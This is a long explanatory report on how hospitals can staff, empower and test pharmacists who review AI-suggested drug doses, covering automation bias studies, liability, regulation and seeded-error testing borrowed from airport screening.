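Asking the model to check itself may not help. In *The Checking Problem*, a tool that verified its own answers reduced the share needing review to 44%, compared with 49% for citations and stated confidence, but it took 2.3 times as long and was the only version to exceed the error limit.

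Other software also misses problems. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* describes pharmacists at a Chinese center for preparing intravenous drugs, who rechecked prescriptions that review software had already approved. One group found problems in 0.24% of about 39,800 prescriptions. Another, working under a more active procedure, found them in 1% of a similar number. Unless the second group received much worse prescriptions, the first probably overlooked most of the problems in its own. A hospital could therefore underestimate how much its routing misses if it relies on busy staff glancing at the released orders.

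Rules for sending suggestions to a reviewer are safer when they don't depend on the model's own assessment. One rule could send every anticoagulant order to a person, and another could send any order for a patient whose laboratory results have changed sharply since the day before. Either rule would send the man's dose to the pharmacist, however confident the AI was.

They wouldn't catch an ordinary antibiotic suggested for a patient whose allergy is recorded only in a free-text note. In the best routing case above, one dangerous suggestion a day is among the 400 that nobody reads. A pharmacist who read a random 20 of those 400 each day would see a dangerous one about every 20 days, and she would still have to recognize it.

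## Who should review, and with what authority

A hospital that sends every anticoagulant order to a pharmacist still has to decide which pharmacist checks it and what happens when the pharmacist wants to stop a dose that the surgeon wants to give.

### Whether experience protects a reviewer

Experienced reviewers resist wrong suggestions better, but many still follow them. In Dratsch and colleagues' 2023 mammogram experiment, even the most experienced radiologists followed more than half of the wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the moderately experienced group correctly rated only 25% of the images with wrong suggestions, compared with 20% for beginners, so most of the benefit of experience appeared in the top group.

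Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right, so a department using a mostly accurate AI could hardly have told experienced radiologists from beginners by their results.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives a more encouraging result for very experienced readers. Nine readers, three at each level of experience, looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on 20 scans, with and without AI. The AI wrongly marked an aneurysm on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as clearly normal 63% of the time without AI and 23% of the time with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones.

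Three people are too few to show that experienced readers are immune. The difference from the mammogram results may also be partly due to the task. A reader can inspect the exact spot the AI has marked, but an overall rating of a mammogram doesn't direct her to a particular spot.

Professional readers also did badly when the AI failed to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2026 study of ten people who read screening mammograms for Britain's National Health Service (NHS). On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI's prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small, and the test set contained far more AI errors than readers would see in a clinic.

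Years of service are only a rough guide to how well someone knows a drug. A pharmacist who has dosed anticoagulants for three years may be a better reviewer of this order than a surgeon with 25 years in the operating room. The pharmacy could send orders flagged by routing rules to its most experienced anticoagulant pharmacist, but it shouldn't count on her to notice problems that nothing on the screen indicates.

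### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A pharmacist who spends years checking an AI's doses may get worse at working out doses herself, and would then have a less reliable figure of her own to compare with the AI's. The best-known evidence for this kind of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes the study by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centers introduced an AI that highlights suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

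Before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063 per colonoscopy.

The researchers didn't randomize doctors to use AI or not, so something else could have lowered detection. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.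 Zhou adds that the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

The patients differed too, but not in a way that explains the drop. The later group included more men (45% compared with 38%), and men have more adenomas, so this should have raised the detection rate.

Healthcare in Europe (2025) reports that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies when they used the AI, still a lower rate than before they had it. A heavier workload would produce that pattern by lowering detection both with and without AI. So would a loss of skill that the AI only partly offset.

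A Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
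|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods, but the trial can't rule out a loss among the experienced doctors. At the lower end of the confidence interval, their rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. The inexperienced doctors also had about 17 months' more practice by the last period, which could have hidden some loss.

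Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may be temporary, because Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other patients. The Polish arrangement is more relevant to a hospital, because its staff will use the AI on most days and have to manage without it when it fails.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a third study. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one center for three years and found that their performance did not decline in colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the research team included developers of the AI, and the doctors might have improved over three years even without it.

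Together, these studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill is unlikely in colonoscopy. They are less reassuring about medication review, because an endoscopist with AI still has to search the whole bowel, whereas a pharmacist with AI may stop calculating doses. Having pharmacists make their own decisions about high-risk drugs before seeing the AI's suggestions would help keep them in practice.

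### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose two pharmacists each catch 80% of dangerous suggestions. It is tempting to conclude that together they miss only 4%, because 20% of 20% is 4%. The general formula is:

**share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses**

The result is 4% only if the second pharmacist catches the errors her colleague missed as often as she catches errors in general. Usually she won't, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose 3 of the pharmacy's 5 daily errors are so obvious that both pharmacists always catch them, while each catches the other 2 only half the time. Each pharmacist still catches 80% overall, but together they miss 10%.

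| How the two pharmacists' misses are related | Missed by both | Get through each day |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 4% | 0.2 |
| Both struggle with the same 2 hard errors | 10% | 0.5 |
| Both miss exactly the same errors | 20% | 1 |

In the last row, a second salary buys no protection at all. This happens if neither pharmacist can see the overnight kidney result.

Each person may also check less carefully because someone else is checking. If both pharmacists relaxed until each caught only 55% of the errors, together they would miss 45% × 45%, or about 20%, even if their misses were unrelated. One careful pharmacist who caught 80% would do as well for half the cost.

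Research on double-checking by nurses supports this caution. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little good evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors or harm.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) is based on observations of nurses giving more than 5,000 doses in a children's hospital. When the hospital required a double check, the nurses nearly always did one, but the second nurse rarely worked independently because the first had usually told the second what to expect. Required checks were not clearly linked to fewer errors, though the comparison is weak because so few of these doses were given without one. When double-checking was optional, the doses nurses chose to double-check had fewer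 and less serious errors. Nurses may check more attentively when they decide for themselves that a dose needs it, but those doses may also have differed in other ways.

A second person can help catch errors under test conditions. In the small trial reported in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018), nurses handled a simulated emergency with planted errors, either alone or in pairs. Nurses working alone noticed a wrong vial 54% of the time, and pairs always noticed it. Pairs also caught a weight-based dosing error more often than nurses working alone, 33% of the time compared with 9%, but most pairs still missed it.

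A second reviewer who sees that a colleague has approved the order may defer to the colleague just as she would to the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021), who gave doctors the same wrong advice but told some it came from an AI and others it came from a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount either way. The trial of AI-trained doctors lacked this comparison, which suggests that much of automation bias is a readiness to follow confident advice from any source.

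The pharmacy should therefore hide the first decision until the second pharmacist has recorded her own. Her review is more useful if she also works from different information. A ward pharmacist who can talk to the patient may learn that he brought a painkiller from home. A colleague reading only the same record would miss this, just as the first reviewer did.

The second check can come from an AI instead of a person. Many breast-screening programs have two people read each mammogram. A Swedish trial, also covered in *Augmentation or erosion?*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. The AI group needed 44% less reading, and readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. Cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI group. The AI replaced much of the second reader's work without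 any sign of harm, but mammography is a narrow and heavily studied task, so the result doesn't justify removing a second pharmacist.

### The power to refuse

Suppose the pharmacist notices that the man's kidney function has fallen to 24 and holds the order. The surgeon is operating and can't answer. The nurse calls to say the dose is late. Another 60 suggestions are waiting for review. Approving the dose would let the nurse give it and the pharmacist move on without waiting for the surgeon.

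To be able to refuse a suggestion in practice, a reviewer needs time to act on the refusal as well as time to read. If contacting a doctor takes 21 minutes, her manager has to count those minutes as work and send someone to cover the queue. She also needs access to the full record, not just the AI's inputs.

Someone with the authority to decide has to be available when the surgeon isn't. The hospital should name that person for every shift and choose someone who doesn't report to the surgeon. As in the sepsis simulation, many of the pharmacist's calls will be about doses that turn out to be safe, and if the senior clinician responds irritably, the pharmacist will stop calling.

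Holding an order can also be dangerous. A man with a blood clot can die without an anticoagulant, so the hospital has to agree in advance what he receives while staff dispute the order. Many hospitals let pharmacists reduce certain doses for poor kidney function under a standing protocol. With such a protocol, the pharmacist could correct this order herself and tell the surgeon later, and refusing it would be little harder for her than approving it.

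The hospital's performance figures can also discourage careful review, because they record a pharmacist's late doses but not the bleeds she prevented. If her manager ranks pharmacists by orders per hour, taking more time over each order lowers her ranking. In the Science Media Centre's collection, Allan Tucker describes a similar pressure on experts who work with AI. An expert who wrongly overrules the system has to defend her decision, so she may feel that agreeing is less risky.

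For high-risk drugs, the hospital could ask reviewers to explain approvals as well as rejections, with short notes such as "kidney result 78, full dose" or "kidney result 24, reduced".

The pharmacist should also have some influence over the AI. If she finds three anticoagulant doses in one morning that rely on yesterday's kidney results and corrects only those, her colleagues still have to catch any others with the same error. She needs to be able to reach someone who can switch off the AI's anticoagulant suggestions the same day.

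### Who takes the blame

Clinicians worry that they will be held responsible for an AI's mistakes. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who prescribe drugs. Respondents were given a scenario in which an AI issued a new prescription and the patient then had a serious reaction. They rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5: the AI's developer, the regulator, the health system, the patient's clinician and the patient.

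The survey included four versions of this story. In two, the AI acted alone and did not report its confidence. In the other two, it reported its confidence and asked the clinician to review the prescription, and the clinician agreed and recorded why. In all four, respondents held the organizations more responsible than the individuals. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and the clinician had agreed anyway. The patient always received the least blame, despite having consented to the AI's involvement.

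LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when the AI reveals its uncertainty and leaves the decision to them. That may be true, but the stories changed several things at once. In the versions with a review, the clinician had also approved the harmful prescription, and respondents may simply have blamed the clinician for that. Respondents were also judging their own profession, and most came from one university-associated hospital system. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that the survey didn't ask about a reviewer with too little time.

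When the clinician had agreed with the AI, respondents blamed the clinician slightly less (by 0.16 points) if the AI's confidence had been high. If courts and managers think the same way, a reviewer protects herself by agreeing with a high-confidence AI suggestion, even when it is wrong.

More than 83% of the clinicians in the survey also opposed letting AI write new prescriptions without clinician approval. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for renewals of low-risk drugs for uncomplicated patients, the sort of work that Utah's pilot gives to an AI. About two-thirds wouldn't permit AI prescribing unless the system passed low-confidence cases to a clinician, and only 5% thought AI companies should be mainly responsible for setting the confidence threshold.

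They wanted different things from the AI depending on the reason for its uncertainty. If the medical evidence favored no single treatment, 71% wanted to see the competing options. If the AI had data on too few similar patients, 47% wanted only the clinical data with no recommendation, and 37% still wanted the options. Withholding the recommendation in the second case makes sense, since the AI has little basis for one and a reviewer may follow it anyway.

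Malpractice law offers reviewers little certainty. Courts generally ask whether a clinician followed the usual standard of care, and *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that no such standard yet exists for AI. A doctor may be liable for following a wrong suggestion or for rejecting a correct one. The review also cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a suggestion, giving a reason other than that the AI made it.

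A written reason protects the pharmacist only if the hospital can also show what was on her screen. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the software vendor CureIS Healthcare, Knight argues that health insurers should keep the exact data, rules and recommendation behind each decision. The vendor has an interest in saying so, but the point also holds for hospitals. Suppose the pharmacist approves a dose and the laboratory releases a kidney result of 24 an hour later. A lawyer who sees that result in the record will ask why she ignored it, and she will need proof that it was released after her approval.

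### What the law requires

By the end of 2026, several rules required or encouraged some form of human review, but few applied directly to a hospital pharmacist checking AI-drafted doses.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support.

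These duties don't apply yet. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, which include most AI medical devices. A system that suggests doses would usually fall under the later date. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so it won't cover many of the programs that propose molecules.

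Article 14 requires two reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters for the reasons given above, but the Act does not require it for a drug dose.

A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and aren't meant to rely mainly on them. The FDA's January 2026 guidance explains how the agency applies this exemption. In a Los Angeles Times opinion article, Hashem Zikry, an emergency doctor who also works for an AI health company, gives the example of software that warns a doctor about a dangerous drug interaction before she signs. He says the exemption doesn't cover AI that advises patients directly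 or makes recommendations in time-critical situations. LaRocco and colleagues say that autonomous agents fall under FDA regulation.

The exemption depends on whether a clinician *could* review the suggestion, but it doesn't require a hospital to check that anyone does. An AI that displays "80 mg, based on kidney result of 78 from yesterday" might qualify and reach the ward without FDA review. The pharmacist would then be one of the main safeguards, partly because lawmakers assumed she would act as one when they wrote the exemption.

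The FDA is stricter about AI in drug manufacturing. In an April 2026 warning letter, it told a manufacturer that an authorized person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The company had used AI to write product specifications and procedures. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) raises the questions of how much review is enough and whether a company may check less when it has shown that a tool is reliable. Until these are answered, quality staff who could be held responsible have little reason to check less.

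The EU's equivalent, Annex 22 to its manufacturing guidelines, was still a draft as of October 19, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026). Scilife reports that the European Medicines Agency aimed to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. Manufacturers should check the Commission's website before relying on either version.

The 2025 draft said that companies should not use LLMs for critical manufacturing tasks, but according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the agency began to reconsider this after the public consultation. The draft also said that if a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it should monitor that person's training and performance as it would for any other manual process. This provision is unusually useful because a company would then need evidence that its reviewers do the job.

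Knight reports that under Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, a medical director must individually review each claim or request for advance approval that a health insurer wants to deny as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. A doctor who signs 50 denials in 10 seconds could hardly meet these requirements. The law covers only denials, so it does not protect a patient whose insurer approves a dangerous drug.

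### Rules that protect the system instead of the patient

Critics argue that such rules give a false sense of safety. Ben Green (2022) compared 41 policies with the evidence on what people can do in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies rely on. In his view, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, and shift responsibility from the agencies and vendors that chose and built them to the employees who operate them. A June 2026 piece in *The Lancet* makes a related point about medicine. In Knight's summary, a human in the loop often provides symbolic reassurance instead of real protection.

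Some failures are invisible to any individual reviewer, however careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw those alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't have calculated either figure. Blaming a doctor for a case the model missed wouldn't help patients in the other hospitals.

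A weak review can make patients less safe if a hospital uses it to justify buying a cheaper model. Suppose the cheaper model makes twice as many dangerous suggestions as the better one. If a pharmacist reviews the cheaper model's suggestions, she must catch more than half of the dangerous ones for it to be safer than the better model without review.

There is still a good case for keeping the rules. If the hospital already has the cheaper model and can't replace it, a pharmacist who catches 20% of its five dangerous suggestions a day still stops one, and abolishing her job would not stop the other four. A legal duty also gives reviewers leverage. Once Article 26 applies, a European pharmacist with 30 seconds per order and no access to laboratory results can argue that her hospital is breaking the law. Patients also benefit from having a named person who can explain and reverse a decision,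 even when the decision was right.

Green's proposal allows human review, but an agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works before relying on it. In a hospital, the managers who buy the AI and design the review would have to do this. They decide how many orders the pharmacist checks per hour and which results appear on her screen. If the man bleeds because the overnight kidney result never reached that screen, an investigation should begin with the managers, even though the pharmacist approved the order.

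## Testing whether the review still works

Managers checking whether a review works usually start with the figures their software already collects, but nearly all of these can look the same whether the pharmacist reads every suggestion or none. Knight points out that at high volume, a health insurer's system may record only a reviewer's name and a timestamp, which show that she clicked but not that she examined anything. The most direct way to measure what share of dangerous suggestions reviewers catch is to plant some.

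### What ordinary records can reveal

The approval rate is a poor measure of care, as the first section explained. A run of days with no rejections is more informative. If dangerous suggestions arrive at random and average 5 a day, a pharmacist who catches 80% of them will catch none on only about one day in 55. A week without rejections therefore almost certainly means that the model has improved or that she has stopped reading.

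*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, lists how often people overrule a system among the things to track after launch. If rejections halve after an update, the manager knows something changed, but not whether it was the model or the way the pharmacist reviews its suggestions.

A high rate of agreement with the AI can mean that the AI is usually right or that the reviewer is copying it. To estimate the AI's influence, a hospital can compare cases where the pharmacist chooses a dose before seeing the AI's with similar cases where she sees the AI's dose first. Suppose her own dose matches the AI's in 90% of the first group, and she approves the AI's dose in 98% of the second. The 8-point gap is a rough estimate of how often the AI changes her answer, though some of those changes will correct her own mistakes. Without such a comparison, agreement figures are hard to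 interpret, including those from Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, which the next section covers.

A very short review time can rule out careful reading. Most adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so a pharmacist who approves a 120-word suggestion after 5 seconds can't have read all of it. A long review time is much weaker evidence of careful reading, because she may have taken a phone call with the order open on her screen. Averages also hide fast approvals. A pharmacist who spends 5 seconds on each of 400 suggestions and 130 seconds on each of the other 100 averages 30 seconds. She may be rubber-stamping most of the queue or sensibly concentrating on the dangerous drugs, so her manager needs to see which orders got the 5 seconds.

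Satisfaction surveys measure comfort better than safety. For example, most of the doctors who edited AI-drafted patient messages trusted the AI after missing most of its errors. Surveys are more useful for learning what logs don't record, such as whether reviewers feel able to hold a senior doctor's order, or which laboratory result they most often have to search for.

### How airports test their screeners

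Airports have tested security screeners with false threats for more than 25 years, using a technique called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener presses a button to report it. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes an early American system with nearly 2,400 images. If a screener missed one, the program stopped the conveyor belt, alerted the screener to the fictional threat and directed a search of the bag.

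*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners took at a European airport over four years. The software added a fictional threat to 2.9% of bags. Screeners who reported something learned immediately whether it was fictional. If it was, they had to examine the same bag again without it, so the test never replaced the inspection of real luggage.

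The researchers compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding it, which would raise a screener from 79% to about 85%. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues had found a link in one set of data and none in another, so the larger analysis considerably strengthens the case that scores on projected images measure a real skill.

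Screeners, however, caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to rate a representative sample of projected images, and Buser and colleagues report that about a third looked unrealistic. A hospital should likewise assume that its reviewers probably catch a larger share of planted errors than of real ones.

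With enough tests, an airport can detect patterns that no supervisor would notice by watching. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research center, describes a study in which screeners under a high workload began to miss more threats after ten minutes, with an initial drop in detection of 2%. A pharmacy could also pool its test results to compare the first and last hours of a shift, but it would need far more planted errors than most hospitals are likely to produce.

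In a close parallel from medicine, Evans and colleagues in effect ran a seeded-error test by adding 50 cancers to a breast-screening service's normal workload. The service caught 70% of them (95% confidence interval about 56% to 81%). Each of the 14 radiologists was given fewer than four of the added cancers on average, so the test measured the service's performance but could not have ranked individual radiologists.

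### Planting errors in the pharmacy

A seeded error is a known error that the hospital places in the review queue and removes before it can do harm. The pharmacy should choose its seeded errors from the failures it found in its trial cases and incident reports, in proportion to how often each kind occurs. With the mix of errors assumed earlier, a set of 60 would contain 24 that the reviewer can notice from the suggestion alone, 12 that require the patient's record, 12 that require an outside source and 12 that require knowing what is missing. If the pharmacy adds extra examples of a rare error because that error can kill, it should score them separately.

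The planted suggestions also have to look real. The easiest source is wrong suggestions that the model itself produced during the trial, because they have its usual wording, layout and explanation. Before the test, a pharmacist who won't take part can try to tell the planted errors from real ones. If she does much better than guessing, the reviewers may also be able to tell them apart. The US Federal Aviation Administration planned a more thorough check in 2000. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) proposed comparing airport screeners' hits, misses and false alarms on real threats and on fictional ones.

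The pharmacy can plant an error in two ways. It can replace the AI's dose for a real patient with a wrong one, much as airports add the image of a gun to the X-ray of a real bag. Everything else on the screen is genuine, but the test delays the patient's real order, and a software fault could send the wrong dose to the ward. Or it can create an invented patient with a full record, as some airports insert complete images of bags that no passenger owns. This is safer and also lets the pharmacy plant sound suggestions to measure the false rejection rate, provided the invented patients appear on the ward list and have ordinary histories. Most hospitals should start with invented patients.

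Patient safety should not depend on someone remembering to remove a seeded error. Each seeded order needs a tag, hidden from the pharmacist, that makes the dispensing system block it even after the pharmacist approves it. Assigning the order to an invented patient with no bed or wristband adds a second barrier. The hospital should try to defeat both barriers before the first test, and keep a list of current seeded errors with someone on duty who can withdraw them all. In a laboratory, a seeded protocol should go in a queue that neither the robots nor the purchasing system can read.

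Scoring needs rules written in advance. A rejection, correction or escalation counts as a catch, but an edit that leaves the error in place counts as a miss. The scorer should also note why the reviewer stopped the suggestion. A pharmacist who holds an anticoagulant order because the ward name looks odd may not have noticed the kidney result, and if she hasn't, she would probably approve the same dose when the ward name looks normal.

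The reviewer should learn the result at once, since she seldom hears about her misses in ordinary work. If she rejects the seeded dose, the software should tell her it was a test before she phones a doctor about a fictitious patient. If she approves it, the software should show her the evidence she missed, then return any real order to her queue.

Because the seed is revealed so early, the test can show that she noticed the problem, but not that she would have held the order while a surgeon argued with her. In a few cases a year, the hospital could ask a senior doctor to play the surgeon, and reveal the seed only at the end. These cases would resemble the airport's covert tests, which cover bag searches and pat-downs as well as X-ray reading.

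### What 48 out of 60 means

Suppose the pharmacists catch 48 of the 60 seeded errors. Their measured catch rate is 80%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 88%. In the invented pharmacy, this means that between 0.6 and 1.6 dangerous suggestions could be getting through each day.

Detecting a change is harder still, because both measurements are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the pharmacy needs approximately:

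**seeded errors in each period = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

Here *p*₁ is the old catch rate and *p*₂ the new one. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the formula gives about 290 seeded errors in each period, so at 5 a day each period would last 58 days. With only 60 in each period, the number in the first test, the pharmacy would detect such a fall about one time in four.

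A fixed standard makes this easier. Suppose the pharmacy decides beforehand to investigate whenever its staff catch fewer than 42 of 60 seeded errors. If the true catch rate is still 80%, a test will trigger an investigation by chance about 2% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 70%, a single test will trigger one more than 40% of the time, and at least one of two tests will do so about two-thirds of the time. A hospital that can't seed 290 errors can still learn a good deal by repeating small tests.

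These calculations assume that the results are independent. If one tired pharmacist reviews half the seeded errors, or the same error appears many times, the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

The total also has to be split by type of error. Here are two invented rounds of testing, before and after a change to the review screen:

| What the reviewer needs | Seeded errors | Caught before | Caught after |
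|---|---|---|---|
| The suggestion alone | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| The patient's record | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| An outside source | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Knowledge of what is missing | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 60 | 48 (80%) | 48 (80%) |

The new screen seems to help people use the record but make them worse at noticing missing steps, and the total doesn't show either effect. With only 12 errors of each type, the drop from 5 to 1 could be chance, so the pharmacy should plant more orders that lack a required blood test before concluding that the screen is the cause. About 36 errors of one type in each period are enough to detect a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 50%.

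A test with mostly easy errors can also overstate how well reviewers perform. If 48 of the 60 errors had been visible at a glance and only 4 had belonged to each harder type, the same pharmacists would have scored about 93% in the first round.

Judging one person takes much longer than judging the service. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended pooling results over time and drawing on a large, representative library of threats. Buser and colleagues put numbers on this with a measure called reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them instead of luck. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long should have:

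**new reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]**

The airport's data fitted this formula closely. On average, each screener needed 125 tests for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The researchers accept 0.7 for comparing groups or as a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person. If four pharmacists shared 5 seeded errors a day, each would need about 170 days to reach 214 tests. Pharmacists may differ from one another more or less than screeners do, so the exact number won't apply to them. A score based on only 10 seeded errors mostly reflects luck, so missing 3 of them isn't a fair reason to discipline someone.

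### Objections to planting errors

Staff may reasonably dislike being deceived at work. The hospital can avoid most of the deception by telling them that it plants errors and why, and keeping only the timing and content secret. The airport's screeners knew the system was monitoring them. Planting errors also serves patients, since the hospital would otherwise learn the catch rate from injuries.

How managers use the scores matters more than the secrecy. According to Buser and colleagues, some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores, and EU rules require extra training for those who score below a threshold. A pharmacist who fears for her job has a reason to warn colleagues about today's planted errors, or to reject anything slightly unusual. The pharmacy would do better to report results for the whole team and give individuals private feedback.

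The added workload depends mainly on when the software reveals that an error was seeded. Reading 5 extra suggestions at 30 seconds each takes two and a half minutes a day. If the pharmacist catches 4 of them and spends 21 minutes on each before the software reveals it, as she might when contacting a doctor about a real order, the test adds another 84 minutes. Preparing the errors takes longer than reviewing them. If an expert needs 20 minutes to build each one, building 290 takes about 97 hours.

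Reusing old seeds saves that time, but reviewers may come to recognize them. At the airport, the catch rate for projected threats rose over the four years, reaching about 90% in the later periods, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of its images every year. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiar images. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't separate good reviewers from very good ones. A pharmacy can check for familiarity by randomly assigning new and old seeds of similar difficulty. If the pharmacists catch 90% of the old seeds and 60% of the new ones, 60% is the better estimate of how often they catch errors they haven't seen before.

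Seeding may also raise the catch rate it is meant to measure. Adding 5 errors a day roughly doubles the share of dangerous suggestions in the queue, which may make reviewers more alert because people tend to miss rare targets. Airports use threat projection partly to keep screeners alert. A hospital that stops seeding after a good result therefore can't assume that the catch rate will hold.

Once the system indicates that a bag contains no fictional threat, screeners may wrongly assume the bag is safe. A pharmacist could make the same mistake if she holds an order and sees no message that it was a test. The order should stay on hold until someone answers her question.

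### Re-reviewing approved orders

A seeded-error test covers only the errors someone thought to plant. To find others, a second pharmacist can re-review a random sample of approved orders without knowing what the first pharmacist decided. Some rejected orders should be mixed in so that she can't assume every order was approved. She works out her own dose from the record as it stood at the time, and a third expert settles any disagreements. The re-review has to happen quickly because some patients in the sample may still be taking a dangerous dose.

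The rate of agreement between the two pharmacists is almost useless here, because they would still agree on about 91% of the 500 suggestions if each rejected 24 at random. The important figure is the number of approved orders that the third expert judges dangerous.

A sample with no dangerous approvals is weak evidence that the review still works. The fairly good pharmacist approves 476 orders a day, and one of them is dangerous. A random sample of 200 approvals has only about a 34% chance of including a dangerous one. If the second pharmacist finds none, the 95% upper limit on the share of approvals that are dangerous is about 1.5% (3 ÷ 200), or as many as 7 a day. The pharmacy gets only 5 dangerous suggestions a day, so the sample can't rule out that the first pharmacist is approving everything.

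A random sample is still useful because any other kind can miss an error nobody expected. But the hospital should add a second sample from approvals that are more likely to be wrong, such as anticoagulant orders or approvals that took only a few seconds. If the 100 riskiest suggestions contain 4 of the 5 dangerous ones, as in the routing example, approvals from that group contain about four times as many misses per order as the whole queue.

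The re-review will also confirm any mistake that both pharmacists make. Later information, such as a bleed or an abnormal result two days afterwards, can expose some of these mistakes if the hospital has kept a copy of the original screen.

### Comparing decisions with and without the AI

None of these tests shows whether the AI caused a miss or the pharmacist would have made the same mistake alone. To find out, the hospital can withhold the AI's suggestion from randomly selected cases, as Lyell and colleagues did when they switched off the warnings for some of their students' patients.

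Doing this with ordinary orders is slow. If the pharmacist works on 20 orders a day without the AI, and 1% of the hidden suggestions are dangerous, she sees a relevant case about once every five days. A quicker way is to use seeded cases, where the pharmacy prepares 120 invented patients for whom the AI's dose is wrong, shows the dose for a randomly chosen 60, and leaves it blank for the rest.

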